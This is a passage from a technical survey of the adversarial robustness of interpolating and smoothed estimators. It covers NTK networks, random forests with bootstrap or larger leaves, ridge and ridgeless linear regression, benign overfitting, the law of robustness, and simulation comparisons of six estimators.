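Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, compare stopping a neural network's training early with continuing until the network fits the data. They work with very wide networks. As the width grows, training by gradient descent approaches kernel regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which gives a formula for the prediction at any training time t.

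Their functions belong to a Sobolev class with smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives whose squares have a finite average. If s exceeds d/2 and training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), the network achieves the best adversarial rate for the class. The rate has the same form as the benchmark above, with s in place of β. Early stopping smooths the fit because training captures the broad shape of the responses first and their finest detail last.

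If training continues indefinitely, the prediction converges to the interpolating function of smallest norm. Hou and colleagues prove that this function's adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(nr^d) as nr^d tends to infinity. Their bound holds for any bounded true function, while Theorem 5 of Peng and Yang concerns the worst case over a class.

The same lower bound applies at any finite training time t above n^(1+6/d). Fitting the noise takes this long because the slowest part of the training error shrinks at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. That eigenvalue is proportional to the distance between the two closest training points, which is tiny in a large sample.

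The two results leave a wide gap. With three features, s = 2 and 1,000 points, the optimal stopping time is about 50, while the lower bound applies only from time one billion, ignoring constants. The theorems show that robustness is eventually lost but don't establish when the loss begins.

Hou and colleagues also analyse a spiky-smooth kernel, made by adding a second kernel of height n^(−1/5) and width n^(−3/d) to the NTK. The resulting interpolator is consistent for smooth true functions, so its overfitting is benign under ordinary risk, but its adversarial risk grows at least as fast as log(nr^d).

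### How far the bound applies to ordinary networks

Peng and Yang's Corollary 1 extends their theorem to neural networks in general. It requires the mean squared training error to be at most C₃²σ²/n, where C₃ is the constant that limits the tolerance in Theorem 5. Under this condition, the network misses no response by more than C₃σ, because even if one point accounted for all the training error, its squared residual would be at most C₃²σ².

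The condition is strict. The proof of Theorem 5 takes C₃ below about 0.67, so the mean squared training error must be under roughly 0.45σ²/n. With 1,000 points, that limit is 0.045% of the noise variance. The corollary would not cover a network with a training error of 1% of the noise variance, even though such a network would seem to fit its data almost perfectly.

The limit on C₃ mostly simplifies the proof, since the expected value of (|ξ_i| − δ)₊² is positive when δ is any fixed multiple of σ. The factor 1/n matters more, but a network that fails the condition can still be vulnerable. If the mean squared training error is 1% of σ², at most 4% of the residuals can exceed σ/2 in absolute value. About 32% of Gaussian errors exceed σ in absolute value, so in a large sample the network must miss the true function by at least σ/2 at about 28% or more of the training points. An adversary can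 exploit those points even if the network does not fit the largest errors.

The distance between training points is a more serious obstacle for images, as it was for the classification theorems. If colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels were uniformly distributed on the cube, an adversary attacking a network trained on 50,000 of them would need to be able to change every feature by up to 94% of its range for an average of one training image to be within reach. Real images are far from uniform, but adversarial changes to them are often too small to see. Corollary 1 rules out optimal robustness for interpolating networks as the sample grows in a fixed dimension, but it does not establish that fitted noise explains the attacks that succeed on image classifiers today.

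## What the regression bound means for forests with bootstrap, subsampling or larger leaves

A forest of fully grown trees that all use the whole sample fits every training response exactly, so the lower bound of Peng and Yang covers it regardless of how its trees choose their cuts. Arnould and colleagues proved that the forest is also consistent if its trees cut at medians and there are at least two features. Its standard risk can therefore vanish while its adversarial risk does not, provided the radius r shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d).

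If the adversary can reach the nearest training point, the expected squared error there is at least σ² for any true function. When the adversary can reach one training point on average, the probability that it can reach at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. The expected squared error under attack is then at least 0.63σ² at every sample size.

Breiman's forest without the bootstrap has the same lower bound, but only simulations suggest that its standard risk vanishes.

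### Leverage under other settings

Most users of forests keep the bootstrap on, and many limit the size of the leaves. To see what these settings change, suppose that f* is zero, that the errors are independent with variance σ², and that the splits ignore the responses. The forest's weights then do not depend on the noise, and the expected squared prediction at a training point X_i is

σ² [W_1(X_i)² + … + W_n(X_i)²] ≥ σ² W_i(X_i)².

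The last weight is the leverage, so the noise in a point's own response contributes at least leverage² × σ². For a large number of trees, the leverage follows directly from the settings:

- With the bootstrap, a fully grown tree returns Y_i at X_i if the point is in its sample. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 0.632.
- If each tree uses m of the n points, drawn without replacement, the probability is m/n.
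- If each leaf holds k points and every tree uses the whole sample, each point gets 1/k of the vote in its own leaf.

The last column of the table multiplies the bound by 0.63, the probability that the adversary has a training point to move to.

| Forest | Leverage | Least expected squared error at a training point | Least expected squared error with one point in reach on average |
|---|---|---|---|
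| Fully grown, no bootstrap | 1 | σ² | 0.63σ² |
| Fully grown, bootstrap | 0.632 | 0.40σ² | 0.25σ² |
| Fully grown, 10% subsamples | 0.1 | 0.01σ² | 0.006σ² |
| Five points per leaf, whole sample | 0.2 | 0.04σ² | 0.025σ² |

Arnould and colleagues point out that the bootstrap leaves no interpolation area, but the spikes remain. At X_i, the forest's prediction lies 63% of the way from the prediction of the trees that omit X_i to the noisy response at X_i.

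For the bootstrap and subsampling rows, the bound holds for any f* even if the splits use the responses. A fully grown tree trained on X_i returns Y_i there regardless of how it chose its splits, and a tree that omits the point never uses Y_i, so the two parts of the prediction have independent noise. The bound therefore applies to Breiman's forest with the bootstrap and fully grown trees, which is what scikit-learn fits by default. In the last row, if the splits use the responses, which other points share a leaf with X_i can depend on Y_i, so the calculation does not carry over.

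None of the theorems on δ-interpolation determines whether the bootstrapped forest is robust. With Gaussian noise, the forest misses each response by roughly 37% of the noise in that response, so its largest miss in a typical sample of 1,000 is between 1.1σ and 1.5σ. This largest miss grows in proportion to √(log n), which is too fast for the theorems on bounded and moderate tolerances to apply. The theorem for larger tolerances shows only that some estimator can be robust at that tolerance. The leverage calculation shows that this forest is not robust when r is of order n^(−1/d).

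A stronger attack does more damage to the bootstrapped forest too. Suppose 100 training points are in reach, the noise is Gaussian, f* is zero and the splits again ignore the responses. The response Y_i has weight 0.63 at X_i but at most 0.23 at any other training point X_l, because only trees that contain point i and omit point l can return Y_i there. The predictions at the 100 points therefore vary largely separately. By the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, which compares the maxima of Gaussian variables, their expected maximum is at least 0.4 times that of 100 independent errors. The expected squared error is therefore at least 1.0σ², compared with 7.7σ² under exact interpolation, and the bound grows as more points come into reach.

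A forest can combine subsampling with larger leaves. If each tree uses a tenth of the sample and has five points in each leaf, the leverage is 0.02 and the bound at a training point is 0.0004σ². But the minimum size must apply to the leaves. A rule that only forbids splitting cells with fewer than five points, like the default in the R package randomForest, still allows a cell of five to split into one point and four.

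Both kinds of smoothing make the forest less detailed. A fully grown tree trained on a tenth of the sample has leaves with about ten times the volume, so with three features they are about twice as wide on average.

### Why a small lower bound is not robustness

The figures for subsampling and larger leaves are lower bounds, and the actual error can be much higher. If all the trees with five points per leaf are identical, the prediction at a training point is the average of five responses. Its expected square is 0.2σ², five times the bound in the table. The error can also be higher because the calculation covers only a single training point, while the adversary can search every input within r.

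Robustness requires a limit on the largest error near an input. One sufficient condition is uniform consistency, meaning that the largest error anywhere in the cube tends to zero. If the expected square of that error tends to zero, f* is continuous, and r tends to zero, then the adversarial risk also tends to zero. Uniform consistency is stronger than robustness requires, because a robust estimator may still have a large error in a region that few inputs can reach when perturbed.

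### How many points a leaf needs

Bettinger, Portier and Saumard (2026), in *Revisiting local regression*, separate a tree's error at x into two parts, one from noise and one from the variation of f* within the leaf. For a Lipschitz f* with constant L and noise with Gaussian-like tails, their Theorem 4 bounds the error by

σ √( (2/k) log((n+1)^(2d)/δ) ) + L × (diameter of the leaf),

where k is the number of training points in the leaf of x. The bound holds for all x at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where δ is again a failure probability. The first term tends to zero if every leaf holds many more than log n points.

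The logarithm appears in the bound because the leaves may depend on the data. The proof bounds the average noise in every box that could become a leaf, so the splits may use the responses. The noise bound therefore also holds for all the trees in a forest simultaneously, and so for their average.

The guarantee is loose at ordinary sample sizes. With 1,000 points, three features and δ = 0.05, the noise term is 4.2σ for leaves of five points and 0.94σ for leaves of 100. *Adaptive Concentration of Regression Trees, with Application to Random Forests* (2015) gives a related bound of order √(log(n) log(d)/k), which depends on the number of features, d, only through its logarithm.

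Larger leaves also average over a wider region, so the best size is a compromise. For a Lipschitz f* and leaves of compact shape, it is of order n^(2/(d+2)) points, up to a logarithmic factor. With three features, that is about 16 points per leaf at n = 1,000 and 250 at n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

### Leaves that never shrink

The second term in the bound requires every leaf to become small, which is hard to guarantee when the tree picks features at random. In *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests*, Martin Bladt and Rasmus Lemvig prove that a single honest tree is uniformly consistent if its longest leaf side tends to zero and its leaves hold about n^β points for some β between 1/2 and 1. Here n is the number of points used for the leaf averages. With a million such points, this means more than 1,000 per leaf, ignoring constants, which is far more than log n. The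 theorem also assumes light-tailed responses and a Lipschitz regression function and input density.

Centered trees fail the first condition. Suppose each cut falls on a given feature with probability p < 1/2. A cell not yet cut along this feature produces two more such cells with probability 1 − p and none otherwise. These cells form a branching process, so the probability that some remain however deep the tree grows is (1 − 2p)/(1 − p). With three equally likely features, half of all centered trees therefore have, in the limit, at least one leaf that spans the whole range of a given feature. Bladt and Lemvig avoid this by forcing a cut on every feature at regular intervals along each path.

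The argument concerns only the choice of features, so cutting at medians does not avoid the problem. A second result of Bettinger and colleagues covers trees that give every feature a minimum chance of being chosen at each cut and leave at least a fixed fraction of the points on each side. They state a bound on the longest leaf side for all inputs at once. Median trees meet these conditions, yet with three features half of them have an uncut leaf in the limit, so the bound can hold only at a fixed input. Even at a fixed input, the resulting guarantee with three features is an error of order n^(−1/157), compared with n^(−1/5) for the best estimators. *A Simple and Effective Random Forest Modelling for Nonlinear Time Series Data* (2025) also bounds the largest leaf by counting the cuts on the way to one leaf, and it appears to need the same correction.

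A forest can avoid this problem even if its trees do not. In an infinite centered forest, the average side length of the leaf around x after s cuts is (1 − 1/(2d))^s for every x, which is 0.026 with three features and 20 cuts. The uncut leaves lie in different places in different trees, so they add little to the forest's error at any one input. For a Lipschitz f*, an infinite centered forest is therefore uniformly consistent if its depth grows slowly enough for each leaf to hold many more than log n points.

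Qiu, Yao and Yu (2026), in *Metric Conformal Prediction via the Conditional Expected Local Radius*, prove uniform consistency for a forest of honest trees grown on subsamples, with random splits that leave a minimum fraction of the points on each side. They control the noise by treating the forest as an average over subsamples whose size grows with n. Their forest estimates the whole distribution of the responses at x, and if the responses are bounded numbers, an accurate distribution at every input also gives an accurate mean.

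Bladt and Lemvig show that bootstrapped honest trees converge at each fixed input if the bootstrap samples for choosing cuts and for computing leaf averages are drawn separately. They leave open whether these trees are strongly uniformly consistent, meaning that the largest error tends to zero with probability one.

### The shape of the leaves

Random splits can make leaves long and thin even as the leaves shrink. Bettinger and colleagues prove that if a tree picks among d features at random and cuts at midpoints, then after N cuts the longest side of the leaf around x is at least 2^√(N/d) times the shortest, with probability at least 1/(24d). With five features and 20 cuts, this bound on the ratio is 4, and it grows without limit as cuts are added. They show that such a leaf cannot attain the best rate for a function that varies equally in every direction. The leaf includes points far from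 x, whereas a compact leaf of the same volume would average about as many responses from closer points.

The result is about single trees. Long leaves make the trees in a median forest differ from one another, so long leaves may help the forest even though they harm each tree.

Their remedy is a tree in which each split must leave at least m points in each new cell, and the longest side of each new cell may be at most β times its shortest, for a chosen β of at least 2. If no split meets both conditions, the algorithm halves the longest side. With m of the order given above, the tree attains the best uniform rate up to a logarithmic factor. The splits may minimise the variance of the responses, as Breiman's do. A forest that averages such trees has the same guarantee.

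Mondrian trees also correct long cells, by choosing features according to the cell's shape. *On the pointwise and sup-norm errors for local regression estimators* (Bettinger, Portier and Saumard, 2025) extends the analysis of the largest error to these and other purely random trees.

### What remains unproved for Breiman's splits

Breiman's rule has neither restriction, and it can produce tiny leaves even when there is nothing to find. Suppose f* is constant. The average of a few responses fluctuates more than the average of many, so a search over all possible cuts often finds its largest apparent improvement near the edge of a cell. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) shows that for any b between 0 and 1, the largest error of a tree with at least one such cut is at least about

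σ n^(−b/2) √(2 log log n)

with a limiting probability of at least 2b/e. For b = 1/2 and a million points, this is an error of 0.07σ with probability 0.37, whereas the plain mean of the responses would typically miss by 0.001σ. Because b can be arbitrarily small, the largest error cannot be guaranteed to fall as any power of n.

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, find the same weakness in trees that estimate how a treatment's effect varies between people. Honest trees, which use separate data for the leaf averages, do little better because separate data cannot help a leaf with hardly any points. Honesty removes only a factor of √(log log n) from the lower bound. The average squared error can still be small. Cattaneo and colleagues also note that theorems requiring balanced splits apply to a different algorithm from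 the standard one.

A tiny leaf adds much to the adversarial risk only if an adversary can move enough inputs into it. Few inputs can reach a leaf created by a single cut near the edge of the cube, so the uniform error can be large even when the adversarial risk is small. Deeper trees repeat the search for a split in every cell and may spread such leaves more widely. In a forest, the tiny leaves may also differ between trees, so their effects may partly average out. The lower bounds for single trees are therefore not enough to determine how the forest behaves.

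A minimum leaf size that grows faster than log n removes the noise problem even for Breiman's splits. The forest is then uniformly consistent if f* is constant. If f* varies, the forest's leaves must also become short in every direction in which f* changes, and nobody has proved that Breiman's rule ensures this throughout the cube.

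## Calculations in linear regression, with and without a ridge penalty

A forest fits noise in small regions around its training points, and an adversary has to reach one of these regions to exploit the noise. A linear fit cannot confine noise to small regions, because changing its coefficients changes its predictions everywhere. An interpolating linear fit spreads the noise over many input directions, and an adversary can use all of them at once. Linear models are also simple enough that we can calculate both risks.

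Let Y = θ*·X + ξ, where X has d features with mean zero, θ* is the vector of true coefficients, and ξ is noise with variance σ². A linear fit predicts θ̂·x. If there are more features than training points, many coefficient vectors fit every training response exactly, and the ridgeless estimator is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm ‖θ̂‖. In this section, inputs are not confined to the unit cube, and the adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most r.

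### Weak directions that absorb noise

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when the ridgeless fit overfits benignly. The inputs must have very many directions in which they hardly vary. Coefficients on these directions can absorb the noise in the training responses. A fresh input has only a tiny component along each of them, so the absorbed noise barely affects its prediction.

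To state the condition in symbols, let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, scaled so that v₁ = 1. Two effective ranks describe the directions after the first k:

q_k = (Σ_{i>k} v_i) / v_{k+1} and Q_k = (Σ_{i>k} v_i)² / Σ_{i>k} v_i².

If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal m. Let k* be the smallest k for which q_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. The first k* directions count as strong and the rest as weak. Overfitting is benign if, as n grows,

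q₀/n → 0, k*/n → 0 and n/Q_{k*} → 0.

The first limit keeps the total variance of the inputs small relative to n, so that the fit recovers the signal. The other two control the noise, which adds a term of order σ²(k*/n + n/Q_{k*}) to the standard risk. The k*/n part is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n points. The n/Q_{k*} part comes from fitting the remaining noise in the weak directions, and it is small only if the effective number of these directions far exceeds n.

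If the distribution of the inputs is fixed and has infinitely many directions, few patterns of variances make overfitting benign. Bartlett and colleagues show that for variances proportional to k^(−α) (log(k+1))^(−β), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. The general condition for benign overfitting is much easier to meet when the number of features is finite but grows faster than n. A few high-variance directions and a small, equal variance in all the others can then be enough.

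### Why robustness depends on the norm

Suppose the adversary moves x to x + u, with ‖u‖ ≤ r. The error of the fit is then

θ̂·(x + u) − θ*·x = x·(θ̂ − θ*) + θ̂·u.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, θ̂·u is at most r‖θ̂‖ in absolute value. The adversary attains this limit by moving x a distance r along θ̂, or in the opposite direction, whichever adds to the existing error. The squared error under attack is therefore

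(|x·(θ̂ − θ*)| + r‖θ̂‖)².

The adversarial risk, averaged over fresh inputs, lies between one and two times the sum of the standard risk and r²‖θ̂‖². A fit with a small standard risk is therefore robust only if its norm is also small. The true coefficients have an adversarial risk of r²‖θ*‖² because the value of the true function changes when the input moves.

### One strong direction and n² weak ones

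In one example, the inputs have one strong direction of variance 1 and n² weak directions of variance 1/n² each. Only the strong direction affects the response, with coefficient β. This example meets the benign condition, since q₀ = 2, k* = 1 and Q₁ = n².

The ridgeless fit first estimates the strong coefficient almost exactly as least squares would, then fits the n residuals, which are nearly pure noise. The weak part of each training input has a length of about 1, and the weak parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the ridgeless fit matches the residuals by adding up the weak parts, each multiplied by its own residual. The squared norm of this sum is about the sum of the squared residuals, or σ²n.

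A fresh input has variance 1/n² along each weak direction, so the stored noise adds only σ²n × 1/n² = σ²/n to the standard risk. Estimating the strong coefficient adds another σ²/n, as it would with least squares. But the stored noise adds about r²σ²n to the adversarial risk. With n = 1,000 and r = 0.1, this is 10σ², compared with the 0.001σ² that the noise adds to the standard risk.

The adversary does this damage without coming near a training point. Fresh inputs are at least about 1.4 away from all of them, because their weak parts are nearly perpendicular too. The bound Peng and Yang prove for all interpolators depends on having training points within the adversary's reach, so it does not account for this damage. The attack moves the input slightly towards every training point with a positive residual and slightly away from every one with a negative residual. Each shift changes the prediction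 only slightly, but a thousand of them add up to about 3.2σ. For a random input the effects mostly cancel, leaving about 0.03σ.

Such an attack can also be hard to notice. Suppose the weak directions are individual features, each with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the adversary changes every weak feature by 0.0001, a tenth of its standard deviation, the prediction moves by about 2.5σ.

### What a ridge penalty changes

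Ridge regression minimises Σ(Y_i − θ·X_i)² + λ‖θ‖², and the ridgeless fit is its limit as λ goes to zero. In the example, the penalty divides the coefficients on the weak directions by about 1 + λ, so the noise part of the squared norm falls from σ²n to about σ²n/(1 + λ)². With λ = 100 and n = 1,000, the noise part falls to 0.1σ². Because the strong direction has far more variance, the same penalty shrinks its coefficient by only about 9%, which gives a squared bias of 0.008β².

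The table gives approximate results for n = 1,000, r = 0.1, σ = β = 1 and Gaussian inputs.

| Penalty λ | Standard risk | Squared norm of the fit | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 1,000 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 9.2 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.0092 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

In this example, a moderate ridge penalty of 30 cuts the adversarial risk by a factor of more than 300 and also slightly lowers the standard risk. The true coefficients would have an adversarial risk of 0.01.

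### The trade-off theorem and its assumptions

Yifan Hao and Tong Zhang reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*. Their Theorem 1 covers the ridgeless fit. If overfitting is benign and the noise variance does not shrink too fast, the standard risk tends to zero while the adversarial risk grows without limit, for any fixed radius. The proof shows that the expected squared norm is at least of order

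σ²n / Σ_{i>k*} v_i.

In the example, the weak variances add up to 1, so this equals the σ²n found above. Hao and Zhang prove a similar result for wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent.

Theorem 2 concerns ridge regression. Write R(λ) for the standard risk with penalty λ and R_r(λ) for the adversarial risk. Under further conditions,

R(λ) / (‖θ*‖² R(0)) + R_r(λ)/r² → ∞

for every choice of penalty. In the example, however, a penalty of √n keeps both terms bounded. The squared bias is then of order 1/n, like the ridgeless fit's risk, and the noise part of the squared norm is about σ².

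The example does not meet the theorem's assumption that the input variances and the signal both decay slowly. Hao and Zhang measure the decay by a "cross effective rank",

s_w = (Σ_{i>w} v_i θ_i²)(Σ_{i>w} v_i) / (‖θ*‖² v_{w+1}²),

where θ_i is the true coefficient along direction i. They require s_w to reach n√max(k*/n, n/Q_{k*}) for some w below k*. In the example k* = 1, so only w = 0 is available. There s₀ = 2, while the required value is √n, or about 32. All the signal lies in one direction, and the variances then drop from 1 to one millionth. This gap leaves room for a penalty that is large for the weak directions and small for the strong one.

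The paper's discussion acknowledges that an estimator using only the leading directions can be both accurate and robust if the variances or the true coefficients decrease rapidly. Hao and Zhang object that users seldom know where to truncate. In the example, a ridge penalty can be chosen without knowing this, because any value from about 30 to 100 works well.

Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem is weaker than the paper's summary, which says that the two risks cannot both be small. The first term divides R(λ) by R(0). Because R(0) tends to zero, this term can grow without limit even when R(λ) also tends to zero, provided R(λ) does so more slowly.

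A suitable penalty does achieve this whenever Bartlett and colleagues' condition holds, provided that ‖θ*‖ and σ stay bounded. Take λ = n(q₀/n)^(1/4):

- Noise adds at most about σ²√(q₀/n) to the standard risk, and at most the same amount to the squared norm.
- The squared bias is at most ‖θ*‖²(λ/(4n) + C√(q₀/n)) for some constant C.
- The part of the fit that comes from the signal never has a larger norm than θ*.

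Since q₀/n tends to zero, the standard risk does too, and in the limit the adversarial risk is no larger than that of the true function. This applies to both examples that Hao and Zhang use to illustrate their conditions, where q₀/n is of order n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/4). The trade-off is therefore between robustness and how fast the standard risk falls, and a fit can be both consistent and robust.

### Interpolation without noise

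If the responses contain no noise, the ridgeless fit is the projection of θ* onto the span of the training inputs, so its norm cannot exceed ‖θ*‖. Hao and Zhang conclude that this fit is always robust. However, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) prove in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that a ridge penalty can still improve robustness.

The two papers measure robustness differently. Donhauser and colleagues allow only attacks perpendicular to θ*, which don't change the correct response. The true coefficients therefore have zero adversarial risk, and any component of the fit perpendicular to θ* is an error the adversary can exploit. The projection has such a component because the training inputs span only part of the space.

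The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, ‖θ*‖ = 1, and the number of features grows in proportion to n. With twice as many features as training points, the ridgeless fit recovers half of θ* and adds a perpendicular part with squared norm 1/4. A small penalty shrinks the perpendicular part faster than it increases the error along θ*. The standard risk weights the two errors equally and is lowest without a penalty, but an attack gives more weight to the perpendicular error.

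The improvement is modest. At r = 0.4, their formula gives an adversarial risk of 0.77 for the ridgeless fit and 0.75 for the best ridge fit. With five times as many features as points, the figures are 1.05 and 0.98, while predicting zero everywhere gives 1. In the noisy example, the penalty reduced the adversarial risk from 10.2 to 0.03. Interpolation can therefore increase a linear fit's adversarial risk even without noise, but fitting noise increases it far more.

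In the same paper, Donhauser and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 adversarially altered points with 8,000 features. Surprisingly, flipping a moderate share of the training labels made the unpenalised classifier more robust. With enough wrong labels, no linear classifier could fit all the altered inputs, so training no longer ended at an interpolating solution. A well-chosen ridge penalty still gave lower risk than no penalty at every noise level.

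### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training minimises the error on training inputs that an adversary has already moved. For a linear fit and training radius ε, the objective is

(1/n) Σ (|Y_i − θ·X_i| + ε‖θ‖)².

Adversarial training in linear regression penalises the norm of the coefficients, much as ridge regression does. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) calculate the standard and adversarial risks of the resulting fit for Gaussian inputs when the sample size and the number of features grow in proportion.

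They first find the best possible trade-off between standard and adversarial risk with unlimited data. Every optimal fit is the true coefficient vector θ* shrunk toward zero. For example, when the noise and the signal both have variance 1 and the attack has radius 0.5 in their scaling, multiplying θ* by about 0.52 gives the lowest adversarial risk. With both risks measured against noisy responses, this shrinkage lowers the adversarial risk from 2.05 to 1.76 and raises the standard risk from 1 to 1.23. Because a fit to unlimited data contains no fitted noise, the trade-off here comes from the slope of the true function.

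With limited data, the norm penalty can also improve predictions on unperturbed inputs. Javanmard and colleagues find that adversarial training at small and moderate radii lowers the standard risk when features outnumber training points. With ten times as many points as features, it does not lower the standard risk, which soon rises as the radius grows. As the ratio of points to features increases further, adversarial training approaches the best possible trade-off between standard and adversarial risk.

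A theorem in Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, appears to rehabilitate the interpolator. If features outnumber training points, adversarial training returns exactly the minimum-norm interpolator, provided that the training radius does not exceed a threshold. For Euclidean attacks, the threshold is

‖θ̂‖ / (n max_i |a_i|), with a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹Y,

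where X is the matrix of training inputs and Y the vector of responses.

In the example of one strong direction, the a_i are practically the residuals. The largest of the 1,000 is about 3.4σ in absolute value, and ‖θ̂‖ is about 32σ, so the threshold is roughly 0.009. Training at a radius of 0.1 therefore does not return the interpolator. With σ = β = 1, the interpolator's training loss at that radius is r²‖θ̂‖², or about 10, compared with about 1.17 for the true coefficients. Among ridge fits, a penalty of about 80 minimises this training loss and gives an adversarial risk of about 0.03.

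The theorem therefore shows that training against a very weak adversary may leave the fit unchanged, but it does not show that the interpolator resists stronger attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues bound the difference between the root mean squared errors with and without an attack, but for an interpolator their bound reduces to r‖θ̂‖, which is 3.2σ here. They also show that the minimum-norm fit can become either more or less robust as features are added. It tends to become less robust when the norm is Euclidean but the limit on the attack applies to each feature separately.

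*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory of benign overfitting to interpolators that minimise norms other than the Euclidean one. This matters for robustness because the way an attack is limited determines which norm of the coefficients governs the damage. For instance, if an adversary can change every feature by up to r, the damage depends on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

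### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, seem to recommend what Hao and Zhang warn against. They consider models with p adjustable parameters of moderate size. If such a model's mean squared training error is below the noise variance by at least ε, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

(ε/σ) √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Inputs have a length of about 1, and their distribution must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function without steep slopes is nearly constant over most inputs. Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction satisfy it. By this law, a model needs about n parameters to interpolate but about nd to interpolate smoothly.

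The proof treats one function at a time. A function with gentle slopes is nearly constant over most inputs, so it is extremely unlikely to match n independent noisy responses. A model with few parameters can represent too few distinct functions for one of them to match by chance.

A linear fit has one parameter per feature, so p = d and the bound is of order √n however many features there are. The weak directions in the example form inputs of the kind the law requires, and the ridgeless fit has a norm of about σ√n, the same order in n as the bound. Adding features to a linear model gives it more parameters but also raises the number needed for smooth interpolation. The vulnerability that Hao and Zhang prove is therefore consistent with the law.

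The same data allow a robust interpolator if the model has more parameters. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough, using a sum of smooth bumps centred on the training points. In the example, one can fit the strong direction by least squares and then add a bump of radius 1 at each training point, with the residual as its height. Training points are at least about 1.4 apart, so no bump reaches another training point and the result fits every response. Fresh inputs are just as far from the training points, so an adversary with radius 0.1 cannot move one into a bump. The adversarial risk is about 0.015 when σ = β = 1, half that of a good ridge fit, but the interpolator has about a billion parameters.

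The law thus gives a necessary number of parameters but does not guarantee that a training method will produce a robust model with them. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites Bombari and colleagues, in whose setting random-feature models stay vulnerable however large they are, whereas certain networks in the neural tangent kernel regime become robust once p reaches about nd.

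Bubeck and Sellke also speculate that a robust model for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters if the effective dimension of the data is about a hundredth of the number of pixels. The robust networks of the time had at most a billion. Bubeck and Sellke note that the law applies only to models that fit some of the noise, so it does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.

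Recent work extends the law to other models and inputs. Peter reports that Shmalo proved it in July 2026 for two-layer networks with weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need overparameterisation too. Peter's theorem replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows heavier tails. Under this condition, the original bound holds as long as the number of parameters, with its logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. Above that limit, the general bound is weaker, and Peter shows that it cannot be much improved for some distributions. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the number of parameters required for smooth interpolation falls from nd to n√d.

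### Classifiers that overfit and stay robust

Chen and colleagues study a linear classification problem in which the two classes are clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with noise of constant size in each of d features, and a small share η of the labels is wrong. Gradient descent on adversarially moved inputs fits every label. The risk under Euclidean attacks approaches η as d grows with the sample size n fixed, provided that ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4) and no faster than √d. This is essentially the best possible value, because the risk counts errors against the noisy labels.

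This result differs from the regression results. A classifier uses only the sign of θ̂·x, so multiplying all the coefficients by ten changes nothing, and a large norm does not in itself reduce robustness. Robustness depends on how far the typical input lies from the boundary between the classes. In the proof by Chen and colleagues, that distance is at least of order ‖μ‖²/√d, which grows without limit under their condition, while the attack radius stays below a constant.

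If d = 10,000 and ‖μ‖ = d^0.4, for instance, ‖μ‖²/√d is about 16. Fitting a few wrong labels tilts the boundary, but an attack of radius 0.1 cannot move most inputs across it. With ‖μ‖ = d^0.2, the ratio is about 0.4, and the theorem does not guarantee robustness.

Chen and colleagues' simulations, with 50 training points and 10% wrong labels, follow this pattern. The attacks had radius 0.1 in the Euclidean norm and 0.01 in the maximum norm, and every classifier reached zero training error. When ‖μ‖ grew as d^0.3 or d^0.4, the adversarial risk fell steadily towards 0.1 as they added features. When ‖μ‖ grew as d^0.2, the risk fell at first and then rose.

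## Simulations and training runs that compare interpolating and smoothed estimators

Peng and Yang also tested their theory by simulation, where they know the true function and can measure the adversarial risk directly. They drew a single feature uniformly from the interval [−2, 2], added Gaussian noise with variance 0.5 to the responses, and used three true functions:

- Case 1: x³ − x
- Case 2: x + cos(3x)
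- Case 3: exp(−x²) sin(5x)

The experiments used training sets of 80, 150 or 300 points. In each of 100 repetitions, they attacked 100 fresh inputs at radii from 0 to 0.1 by searching a dense grid around each input for the largest squared error.

### Six estimators with one feature

The simulation compares six methods:

- The smoother fits a polynomial of degree 7 to the training points near x, giving them equal weight. A separate sample of 100 points determines how wide the neighbourhood should be.
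- Two δ-interpolating variants alter the smoother only at the training points. One uses δ = 0.75√(log log n), which is 0.91 for 80 points, and the other uses δ = 0.3.
- The singular-kernel estimator is an interpolating local polynomial of the type that Chhor and colleagues proved optimal for the standard risk.
- The 1-nearest-neighbour rule also interpolates.
- The minimum-norm network has one hidden layer of any width and the smallest weights that fit every response.

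The table gives the median squared error in Case 1 with 80 training points.

| Method | Largest miss allowed at a training point | No attack | Attack with r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother | no limit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Looser variant | 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Tighter variant | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular kernel | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| 1-nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm network | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

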